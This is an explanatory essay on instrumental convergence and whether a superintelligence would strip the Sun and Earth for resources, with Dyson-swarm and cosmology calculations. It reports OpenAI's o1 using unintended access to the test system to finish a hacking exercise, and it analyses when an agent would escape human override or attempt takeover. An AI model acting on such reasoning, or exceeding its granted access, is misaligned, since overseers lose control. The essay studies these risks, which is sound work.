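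The best reply is that the theorem was meant to be combined with other arguments. Matter and energy are useful for many goals, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems show when an agent would harvest a region it doesn't care about. The two results make a stronger case together than separately, but they apply only to agents that fit the models, and they leave out agents that care enough about people.

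Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the robot's "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can move between but never leave. If there are 97 dream states, the robot has 100 possible end points, and by the same counting argument 97% of the reordered reward functions favor Dreamland. By that reasoning, designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.

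That seems too easy, because a clever agent would notice that the dream states are nearly identical and value them about equally. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states, and this applies to the argument about shutdown too.

A defender of the theorem can respond by counting only the differences that matter to the agent's goal. To an agent that wants to build bridges, counting one sheep is as useless as counting a thousand, while the outside world offers many different bridges. This answers Dreamland, but it assumes that the agent's goal is about the outside world. That is reasonable for an AI that a company builds to do useful work, though it doesn't follow from the theorem.

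Thorstad also doubts that reordering an agent's rewards tells us anything about how it will behave. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, one place on the left at 2 and one on the right at 1. It switches itself off, even though other orderings would have made it stay on. Perhaps the agent is lucky to have these values, and slightly different training would have produced others. Thorstad compares this with someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. This person could also commit many other crimes against her, such as blackmail and murder. Counting them increases the number of reorderings that favor crime but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

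The comparison is fair if we know that training gives AI systems decent values. If we know nothing about their values, treating all the orderings as equally likely is one way to express that ignorance. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so the orderings aren't equally likely in practice, but it's unclear how often designers succeed.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic. On this view, an AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but not dangerously. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the amount it could achieve outweighed the harm. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies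 and refused to give everyone tumors to speed up the research.

This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do if it found such a plan itself and could carry it out. A superintelligence would also have far more to gain than any existing system.

### Would random desires lead to resource-seeking?

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires might be random. The agent gives each possible world a value, and we have no reason to expect it to prefer one world to another. It is as likely to value a world a given amount above the average as the same amount below, and we can't infer from how it values one world how it values the others. Gallow then asks which choices the agent would make.

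In a single decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. With *n* acts, the agent has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. For three acts, that minimum is 25%. If there are four acts and one is to leave everyone alone, the agent has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing it.

Gallow does find some tendencies. Under a further assumption about how the values are distributed, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions it is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, and it tends to favor choices that give it more choices later.

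In one example, an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking a prize ends the game. Each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favorite. The agent takes the first prize only if that is its favorite, so it has a 90% chance of waiting. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result about the robot.

An agent that wants more choices may still risk its survival to get them. Suppose the safe option ends the game, while an agent that plays Russian roulette and survives gets to choose again. The agent may be likely to play, because playing can lead to many more choices. A tendency toward an option also doesn't mean the agent will probably choose it. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say 500,000,000. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

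Under the assumptions behind this last result, we could infer nothing about how much an agent values one world from how much it values another. Hardly any recognizable goal works like this. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, values two worlds with a million paperclips equally, even if their weather differs. If an agent ignores most details of the world and cares about the amount of something, then resources that produce more of it are useful much more often than Gallow's results suggest. This reply does assume something about the agent's desires, as Gallow could point out, but the assumption is modest, and systems trained to produce results are likely to satisfy it at least roughly.

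In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies with an argument that assumes no distribution over goals. Suppose an agent considers its goal settled, needs time to achieve it, and sees no benefit in letting humans override it. If it would succeed 90% of the time when left alone, a 10% chance that humans will override and stop it lowers its chance of success to 81%. Reducing the chance of an override would help the agent whatever its goal was, unless the goal depended on the welfare of the people who could override it.

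Clark says that this value becomes an incentive only if the agent has a worthwhile way to act on it, and concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive's direction without also knowing its size. An agent might respond by obeying, or by making itself indispensable. An agent that was truly unsure of its goal might prefer to defer to humans. Clark's argument also gives an agent a reason to escape human control, but not a reason to use up a planet.

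### When can we rank options by power?

Tarsney defines power more generally, as the range of probabilities an agent can give to the possible outcomes. If a new position lets an agent do everything it could do before and a little more in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose that position, and will even take a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's range because they can help with whatever it tries to do.

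Real choices rarely look like this, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. The proof uses two positions that appeal to different kinds of agents.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

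| Agent | Expected score in A | Expected score in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, nine score 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses A because it only needs to avoid a disaster, while the hard-to-please agent chooses B because it needs a particular outcome. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't say which position it would find more powerful.

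The problem becomes less serious near absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can do at least as well as it could with less, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an AI that has a good chance of dominating the world than about one that faces strong rivals.

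Even then, the agent has to compare trying to take over with what it would get otherwise. Suppose it scores its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and expects 0.6 if it doesn't try. If success would bring the best outcome and failure the worst, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60%. An agent that already expected 0.99 would need a chance above 99%. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the related criticism that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways, and that without it the trade-offs become much more complicated.

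Power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. They would have to compete only if they wanted different things and wouldn't defer. Energy is harder to share than a decision, because two agents can't both use the same joule. An agent that wants control might therefore coexist with humans who want the same things, but an agent that wants all the sunlight can't get it without depriving plants.

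The strongest reply to Tarsney's negative result is that a superintelligence might well get close to absolute power. Tarsney also notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But an agent that would use absolute power might not take great risks to get it, and might not need much matter once it had it.

### Agents that might stop early

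An agent's goal may give it a reason to stop. A satisficer, for example, accepts an outcome that is good enough. Suppose a satisficer will accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing 100 paperclips. Running a small machine for an afternoon might qualify, and then the satisficer would not need to take over a steelworks.

Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer could also meet its target by building a maximizer. For a lazy person with the power to create hardworking servants, creating them might be the laziest way to get something done. Similarly, a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, or rewrite its own code to stop being lazy.

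Yudkowsky's argument shows only that satisficing doesn't rule out a dangerous plan. A satisficer that examines simple plans first will find the paperclip machine before it works out how to build a superintelligence. The argument is stronger for a job such as curing aging, where there may be no easy plan to find first. It also assumes that nothing else in the satisficer's standards counts against building a maximizer. Yudkowsky presents it with some hesitation and asks critics to answer the simpler arguments first.

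An agent can also have a bounded utility function, meaning its score can never exceed some limit. For example, an agent with *x* units of energy might score x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With 9 units it scores 0.9, and doubling its energy would raise its score to about 0.947. With 99 units it scores 0.99, and doubling its energy would raise its score only to about 0.995.

Suppose an agent values having x units of resources at x/(x + 1), and every attempt to double its holdings carries a 1% risk of losing everything. With 9 units, it should try, because the expected value of trying is 0.99 × 0.947, or about 0.938, which is more than the 0.9 it gets from keeping what it has. With 99 units, it should not try, because the expected value is 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985, which is less than the 0.99 it already gets. If the risk were one in a million, it would keep doubling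 until it had about 500,000 units, and if doubling had no risk or other downside, it would never stop.

An agent with bounded utility therefore stops when getting the next unit would mean giving up something it values more, not when it has "enough". All the agents in Tarsney's proofs have bounded utility, and they still prefer more power when they give up nothing to get it. Such an agent with nearly all the Sun's light would gain almost nothing from Earth's share, but it would still take that share if it was indifferent to Earth and gave up nothing by doing so.

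### Impatience and deadlines

Steep discounting, which means valuing later rewards much less than earlier ones, makes investments less attractive. Suppose a solar collector takes 1 unit of energy to build and returns 0.1 units every year forever. An agent that values each year's energy at 95% of the previous year's would value the returns at 1.9 units today and build the collector. An agent that used 90% would value them at only 0.9 units and wouldn't build it.

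For Bostrom's impatient agent, the value of launching a probe depends on how long the return takes to arrive. If a return keeps 90% of its value for each year of delay, a wait of 100 years reduces it to about 1/38,000 of its original value, and a wait of 1,000 years divides it by about 6 × 10⁴⁵. A probe that copied itself might gather enough to justify waiting 100 years, but hardly 1,000.

Impatience would not protect Earth, though, because the Sun and the material on Earth are close by and would be among the first resources an impatient agent used. Discounting the future steeply would do more to protect distant galaxies.

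Limiting a goal in time can restrain an agent more effectively than limiting it in space. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. An agent whose only goal is to keep a greenhouse warm until Friday has no use for a collector that takes a year to produce as much energy as was used to build it, though it might still steal a neighbor's generator. But if the goal is to keep the greenhouse warm forever, the agent has reason to expand, like Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet.

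### Is one unlimited desire enough?

Yudkowsky doubts that training would reliably produce limited goals. He thinks a utility function covering everything the agent knows about the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a messy utility function with a hundred parts, at least one part will probably have no limit. The AI can then always do slightly better by using more energy, which gives it a reason to enclose the Sun.

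Suppose 99 parts of the function can each add at most 1 to the agent's score, and the last part adds a billionth for each star the agent controls. While the agent has only one star, the last part hardly matters. With 10²⁰ stars, that part adds 100 billion, while the others together add at most 99. An agent could therefore seem content while its options are limited and become very ambitious when they expand.

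The argument is weakest where it uses simplicity to infer what training will produce. Training rewards behavior, and a system that completes its task and then stops may score as well as one that never stops wanting more. Training may also give a system habits and rules that a utility function doesn't describe well. If the agent does have a hundred desires, one could be an equally unlimited desire not to destroy living worlds. We can predict what the agent would do from its unlimited desire for energy only if no other desire opposes it strongly enough.

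### Would developers keep building more ambitious systems?

Yudkowsky's simpler argument concerns companies rather than utility functions. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or another company would continue. Similarly, some people retire after making a million dollars, but others still try to make billions.

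The argument is strongest against the hope that every superintelligence will happen to be easygoing. If each new system had an independent 5% chance of being highly ambitious, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 systems was. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because developers copy each other's methods. An ambitious system would also have to escape the control of governments and any powerful AI systems that already existed. Yudkowsky himself says an international treaty shutting down superintelligence development would be an answer.

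Yudkowsky also argues that ambition comes with ability. The chess program Stockfish has no passion for winning, but it fights for every pawn because keeping pawns usually helps it win. One could build a version that gave away pawns when a win was certain, but it wouldn't be simpler. Similarly, he doubts that an AI could cure cancer without being tenacious.

Persistence at a task is different from wanting more resources. Stockfish searches hard for the best move but never tries to get a faster computer, because it can consider only chess moves. A general agent could consider buying or stealing one. Stockfish therefore shows that a system can be extremely persistent within limits, but not that those limits would hold for a system that understood the rest of the world.

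Companies also have reason to reject some kinds of ambition in AI. A customer wants an accounting system that keeps looking until it finds the error, but not one that empties the company's bank account to buy computers. Commercial pressure favors persistence and discourages detectable theft. It offers less protection against a system that behaves well until it is too strong for the threat of replacement to matter.

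### What have AI systems taken without permission?

Yudkowsky's example of a real system going beyond its intended access comes from OpenAI's tests of o1, a model released in 2024. Before adding safety measures, OpenAI gave an early version a security exercise that required it to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one attempt, the target failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model looked for another way to complete the exercise and found that a different fault let it reach part of the system running the tests. It used that access to start a new copy of the target and get the text. According to OpenAI, the test infrastructure remained secure.

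Yudkowsky traces this persistence to the model's training. OpenAI rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, and the model learned to notice its errors, go back and try other approaches. The same habits helped it get around a broken exercise.

The incident is a good example of an AI using access it wasn't meant to have because the access helped with its task. But it was a single attempt, so we can't infer from it how often a model would do this, and the model had been assigned to break into a computer. OpenAI describes the model using the access to finish the exercise, not collecting more than it needed. A superintelligence with an equally limited task might also stop when it finished, but one with a goal it could always advance a little further would have no such stopping point.

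Simpler systems have shown something closer to hoarding. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When researchers put it in places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible in a place where they were plentiful, and in new surroundings it cut down the forest.

Training taught these agents to collect keys or wood for their own sake, not because they had reasoned that the resources would be useful for some later goal. A capable agent with the same tendency would keep collecting even when it had no use for more. Thorstad responds that such examples often involve very simple systems and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That ability should make this particular error less likely, but a system can still make a mistake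 it is able to explain.

Researchers have measured power-seeking in small simulated worlds, where they can calculate how many options each move leaves open. Clark, who reviewed the evidence in August 2026, is cautious about applying such findings to the most advanced models, and writes that it is still an open question whether those models internally treat shutdown as something to avoid.

Good behavior by current systems would also be limited evidence about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a friend who seems to have no ambition to rule the universe. Nobody has ever offered it to him, so we don't know what he would do if he could have it.

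## How much is within reach, and what share of it is Earth?

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth's share of that follows from geometry. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks as much of it as a flat disk with Earth's radius *R* would, and the disk's area is πR². Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / (4d²).

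With Earth's radius R = 6.37 × 10⁶ meters and its distance from the Sun d = 1.496 × 10¹¹ meters, Earth's share of the Sun's output is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky got the same figure from OpenAI's o1 and checked its order of magnitude with the same two distances. Earth's share is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is 10,000 times human energy use, which *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* puts at about 17 trillion watts. But the Sun gives off as much energy in 14 thousandths of a second as Earth receives in a year.

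Earth's share is far smaller when the total includes other stars. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated how much of the universe a probe sent now could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. That region holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ord puts the stars' combined light at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and the sunlight reaching Earth is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of that.

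These totals are upper limits. A civilization whose probes traveled at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and it may be impossible to use.

### Building a Dyson swarm from Mercury

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could build a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury, which is close to the Sun and mostly metal. A sphere the size of Mercury's orbit has an area of about 4.2 × 10²² square meters. Half of Mercury's mass would cover it with 3.9 kilograms per square meter, the same as an iron sheet half a millimeter thick. This is more than enough, since the collectors could be mirrors of much thinner film on a light frame.

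Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. The builders could collect far less than that at first, so the plan relies on a feedback loop. Machines mine Mercury and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The collectors beam energy back to the mine, which can then launch more material.

Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that a third of the sunlight striking the collectors becomes useful energy at the mine, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that half the material is suitable for collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit.

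One square kilometer of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting material after losses. Lifting each kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so the first square kilometer can launch about 33 kilograms a second, or a million metric tons a year. Half of that material is enough to build more than 130 square kilometers of collectors. Each working square kilometer then supplies the energy for another 130 every year.

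At this rate, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years. The last collectors would reach their orbits about five years after that. Earth would therefore get almost normal sunlight for about three decades after mining began, then lose nearly all of it within about four years, unless the builders left a gap for the light to reach Earth.

The masses and energies in this plan follow from physics, but the schedule is a guess. It assumes machines can do all the work without people, and it depends heavily on the five-year processing time. If each batch took 50 years, the swarm would take two or three centuries to build. The size of the first array matters much less, since starting with a thousandth of the panels would add only one or two five-year cycles.

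A complete swarm might also be hard to maintain. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which discusses the astronomer Brian Lacki's work on how swarms fail, explains that only so many belts of collectors can fit around a star without crossing. Collectors that cover every direction also move at very different velocities. At Mercury's distance they orbit at about 48 kilometers a second, so a collision could destroy both and scatter debris. Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider collisions a major difficulty, because the collectors would have plenty of energy for steering.

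### Sending probes to other galaxies

A swarm could supply the energy to launch probes that copy themselves when they arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching them from fixed machines, such as long magnetic guns, so that the probes carry fuel only for slowing down. They calculate how long the swarm would have to run to launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

| Rocket used for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Running time needed |
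|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fission probes are the heaviest, at 35 metric tons each, but the fusion launch takes longest because its 15-ton probes travel faster and go to more than six times as many galaxies. The antimatter probes weigh only 5 kilograms each, but they travel so fast that a dust grain can destroy one, so the plan sends 40 to each galaxy instead of two. Even 4.1 billion galaxies is fewer than Ord's 20 billion, partly because coasting probes lose speed as space expands and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

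Leaving Earth its sunlight would lengthen the six-hour launch by about 10 microseconds, so an agent that wanted the Sun only to power the launch would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's share.

The running times depend heavily on a guess about the payload. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a machine able to rebuild a civilization's industry could weigh 30 grams, by analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. With a payload of 500 metric tons, their upper limit, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space contained ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, even reaching galaxies outside the Milky Way's small group would become problematic.

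### Taking the Sun apart

Sunlight carries away only a small part of the Sun's energy. By E = mc², the Sun's mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. At its present brightness, the Sun will give off about 0.03% of that over the next five billion years. The Sun will never burn most of its hydrogen by itself, but fusing all of it would release about 15 times as much energy as that sunlight.

Ord describes a more efficient method. Matter that spirals into a black hole through a surrounding disk can turn 5.7% of its mass into light. Doing this with the whole Sun would yield about 170 times as much energy as the next five billion years of sunlight. It would require a black hole, and astronomers know of none near the Sun.

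Taking the Sun apart is much harder than taking Mercury apart, because lifting a kilogram off the Sun's surface takes about 190 billion joules, roughly 20,000 times as much as on Mercury. But fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it, so in principle the Sun contains more than enough fuel to power its own removal.

Speed is a bigger problem. Dismantling the whole Sun would take as much energy as it now emits in roughly 20 million years. To finish in 10,000 years, an agent would need about 2,000 times the Sun's present power. If even a tenth of this escaped as heat, Earth would receive 200 times as much energy as it does now, and nothing on its surface could survive without an enormous shield.

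An agent that wanted the Sun to last longer could remove only part of its mass. SC2_Alexandros (2025), a LessWrong user, argues that a long-lived superintelligence would do this even if its goal was to make humanity last as long as possible, and that the dimmer Sun would freeze Earth. By the essay's formula, halving a star's mass makes it about 11 times dimmer and extends its life by a factor of about 5.7. The formula is for stars between 2 and 20 times the Sun's mass, so it gives only rough numbers for the Sun. The conclusion that Earth would freeze also leaves out ways of keeping it warm, which could take much less energy than the agent saved.

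If stored mass is worth more to an agent than starlight, Earth's sunlight is less valuable to it, but the Sun itself is more valuable. Keeping natural sunlight would then mean giving up the whole Sun, which holds more than 99% of the solar system's mass but is only one of at least 10²¹ stars in the reachable universe.

### What would it take to spare Earth?

An agent could keep Earth alive in several ways, some of which would require it to give up far more than others. The table gives each amount as a share of a particular total.

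| Way of sparing Earth | What the agent gives up | Physics or guess? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows Earth | At least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light | Physics |
| A ring that is always open | At least 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light | Physics |
| Lamps for plants | About 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's light | Partly guesses about efficiency |
| Leaving Earth's material alone | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass | Physics |
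| Leaving the whole Sun alone | One of 10²¹ to 10²³ reachable stars | Physics, but the number of stars is uncertain |
| Waiting a month | About 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies | The rate of loss is physics, the month is a guess |

A single layer of solar collectors at Mercury's distance, with a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, would lose more than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light that hits Earth. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and for someone on Earth to see all of it, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometers across. About 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light would pass through, 30,000 times as much as Earth receives. A second layer farther out could catch nearly all the light that missed Earth, bringing the loss close to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

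The gap would also have to move. Collectors at Mercury's distance go around the Sun in 88 days, so they would keep overtaking Earth. Each one could turn edge-on to let the light through as it passed in front of Earth. It would be simpler to keep a ring open along Earth's whole orbit, so that the collectors didn't have to track Earth. A band as wide as Earth around the whole orbit has an area of about 2πd × 2R. Dividing by 4πd² gives R/d, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is almost 100,000 times as much light as the moving gap lets through, but still less than 1/20,000 of the Sun's output. Without a second layer to catch stray light, the ring at Mercury's distance would let out about 0.7% of the Sun's output.

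Even the ring would need maintenance. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so each collector would still have to turn edge-on twice per orbit. Collectors that broke down could drift in front of Earth and block its sunlight.

**The swarm's waste heat.** To keep Earth's climate as it is, the agent would have to aim the swarm's waste heat away from Earth as well as let sunlight through. Nearly all the energy the swarm collects eventually leaves it as heat, unless the swarm stores the energy or beams it away. If the heat spread evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power from the swarm in infrared as it now receives from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. Doubling Earth's incoming energy would warm it by around 50 °C, before counting the further warming from extra water vapor from the oceans. The agent could avoid this by sending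 the heat above and below the plane of the planets, for example. This is physically possible, but how much the agent would give up depends on the design.

**Artificial light.** The waste heat from a closed swarm could keep Earth warm, and lamps could provide the light that plants need. BioNumbers' *Global net primary productivity in terms of energy units*, an entry in a Harvard database, gives the average sunlight reaching the surface as 160 watts per square meter, of which plants store about 0.13%. Over the whole planet, plants store about 10¹⁴ watts. To supply that much, lamps would have to give off about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts if they shone only in the colors that plants use best and plants stored 5% of this light.

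If a third of the sunlight became electricity and half the electricity became light, the lamps would use about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output, less than a tenth of what the moving gap gives up. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight with the same losses would use about six times what the gap gives up. The 5% is an optimistic guess, and the lamps would also have to imitate the daily and seasonal rhythm of light that wild plants and animals depend on.

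Earth has about 18 times the mass of Mercury and makes up half the mass of the four inner planets. An agent that wanted nearby rock and metal would therefore give up a lot by leaving Earth alone, at least at first. But it would not need Earth to build the swarm, which takes less than 0.1% of the planets' total mass. The Sun also contains more than 4,000 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium, though they are much harder to extract.

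Earth is also harder to mine than Mercury. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about seven times as much energy, and pulling the whole planet apart would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week. An agent looking for material that is easy to mine would probably start elsewhere, although its factories might already be on Earth.

**Heat from industry on Earth.** Heat from factories could make Earth unlivable long before a swarm blocked the Sun. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and adding 1.4% to that would warm it by about 1 °C. To stay below that limit, industry could use at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 100 times what people use now. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would pass the limit in less than seven years. The agent could avoid this by moving heavy industry into space, but it might have to grow more slowly until then.

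### How much does delay matter?

An agent that spared Earth would probably lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it gave up. Redwood Research guesses that keeping people alive would delay the agent by less than a month, and considers a delay of more than a year very unlikely. Ord's calculation shows how much of the reachable universe the agent would lose through such a delay.

The edge of the reachable universe, measured on a map that expands with space, moves inward by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

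3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A year's delay loses a little less than one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, or about three out of 20 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy on average.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

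At Ord's rate, it would take a delay of more than five years to lose a billionth of all resources, Redwood Research's upper estimate for preserving Earth. A two-day delay would lose a trillionth, the share it suggests for keeping people only as emulations. These estimates are consistent with the physics, but the actual length of the delay would depend on how quickly AI could build an industry in space and how much it needed Earth's surface to do so.

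In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a reader also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thought that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should estimate hours or days. If so, the faster the takeoff they predict, the less an AI would lose by keeping humans alive.

An agent might also have its own reasons to wait. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster, or the launch more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion. A probe's speed matters far more than an early start. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes launched at 99% of light speed can reach more than five times as many galaxies as those launched at 80%.

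Stars also burn fuel during a delay. The Sun turns about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass into light each year. For an agent that could use mass directly, this loss is tiny compared with the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. An agent that could use only starlight would lose about a ten-billionth of a Sun-like star's lifetime output each year, which is comparable to the loss from galaxies.

These figures are for all agents together, or for one agent without rivals. In a race, a competitor that got a few days ahead might take a much larger share of what was left, so an agent that accepted even a short delay could lose a great deal. Whether an agent would accept that loss depends on what it wants.

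To get this rate, Ord also assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If dark energy weakened so much that the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a probe could reach, and waiting would matter much less. If it grew denser, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving an agent much less time. When Ord wrote, measurements fit a constant density but didn't rule out the alternatives.

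### Is the biosphere worth burning?

*But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that burning a square meter of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a square meter of sunlight provides in a day. The author gives this figure from memory, but it is about right. At an average of 160 watts, a square meter receives 1.4 × 10⁷ joules a day, and ten times that is about 10⁸ joules. Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square meters of land, so the total is

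10⁸ × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10²² joules.

The Sun gives off this much in about 40 microseconds. An estimate from the carbon in living things gives a similar answer. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts that carbon at about 550 billion metric tons. At BioNumbers' figure of 39.9 kilojoules per gram of carbon, that is 2.2 × 10²² joules, or about 58 microseconds of the Sun's output.

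The biosphere is therefore almost worthless as fuel to an agent with a finished swarm, but it could power an industry the size of humanity's for 28 years. Suppose such an industry doubles every year, only energy limits its growth, and each new solar collector takes a year to return the energy used to build it. Burning the biosphere would provide enough energy to build collectors with 28 times the industry's present power, so the industry would reach 29 times its present size almost five years ahead of schedule. At three galaxies a year, that head start would be worth about 15 galaxies.

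The advantage shrinks quickly as the industry grows. Once the industry used as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, the same fuel would put it only about a day and a half ahead. The example also exaggerates the benefit, because a real industry would be short of machines and materials as well as energy, and harvesting every forest would take time and energy.

Turning living things into machines would be less attractive than burning them. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, studied tiny robots that copy themselves by consuming living matter. He assumed the chemical changes would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Burning dry plant matter releases only about 18, so the robots would need another source of energy, and their waste heat would limit how fast they could spread.

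An agent that wants energy would gain more from the land under a forest than from the forest itself. A solar panel that turns 20% of average sunlight into electricity produces 10⁸ joules per square meter in about 36 days, and then keeps producing power. An agent in a hurry would therefore have more reason to clear the forest for panels than for fuel, and it would get the fuel anyway.

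## What does the absence of visible alien expansion tell us?

If one civilization could send probes to billions of galaxies, another might have done so long before humans existed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) estimates that crossing the Milky Way in slow ships would take about 100 million years, roughly 1% of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody appears to have settled the solar system, and astronomers have not confirmed any case of a civilization harvesting a star or a galaxy. The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

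A superintelligence that collected all the energy it could would be hard to miss. If many civilizations had built one, and most of these systems behaved as the resource-seeking view predicts, we should see signs of them. How strongly the absence of such signs counts against that view depends on how many civilizations there have been.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a simple model of expanding civilizations, which they call grabby. A grabby civilization spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, prevents civilizations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. Quiet civilizations don't do all of this and are much harder to see.

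### Hard steps and the power law

The model starts from a 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Humans appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will last about 10 billion years. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection with the Sun's lifespan, so it is odd that the two times are so similar. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared when Earth was young. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On nearly every planet, the star dies before intelligent life evolves, and on the few planets where it does evolve, it tends to arrive late.

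Carter explained the delay with "hard steps", events that must happen before intelligent life can appear. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The origin of life might be one.

Suppose a step happens on average once every *a* years, and a planet stays habitable for a much shorter time *T*. The chance that the step happens in time is about T/a. With two such steps, the chance that both happen is about T²/(a₁a₂), and in half of those cases they happen in the right order. With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all is proportional to

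Tⁿ.

If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce intelligent life.

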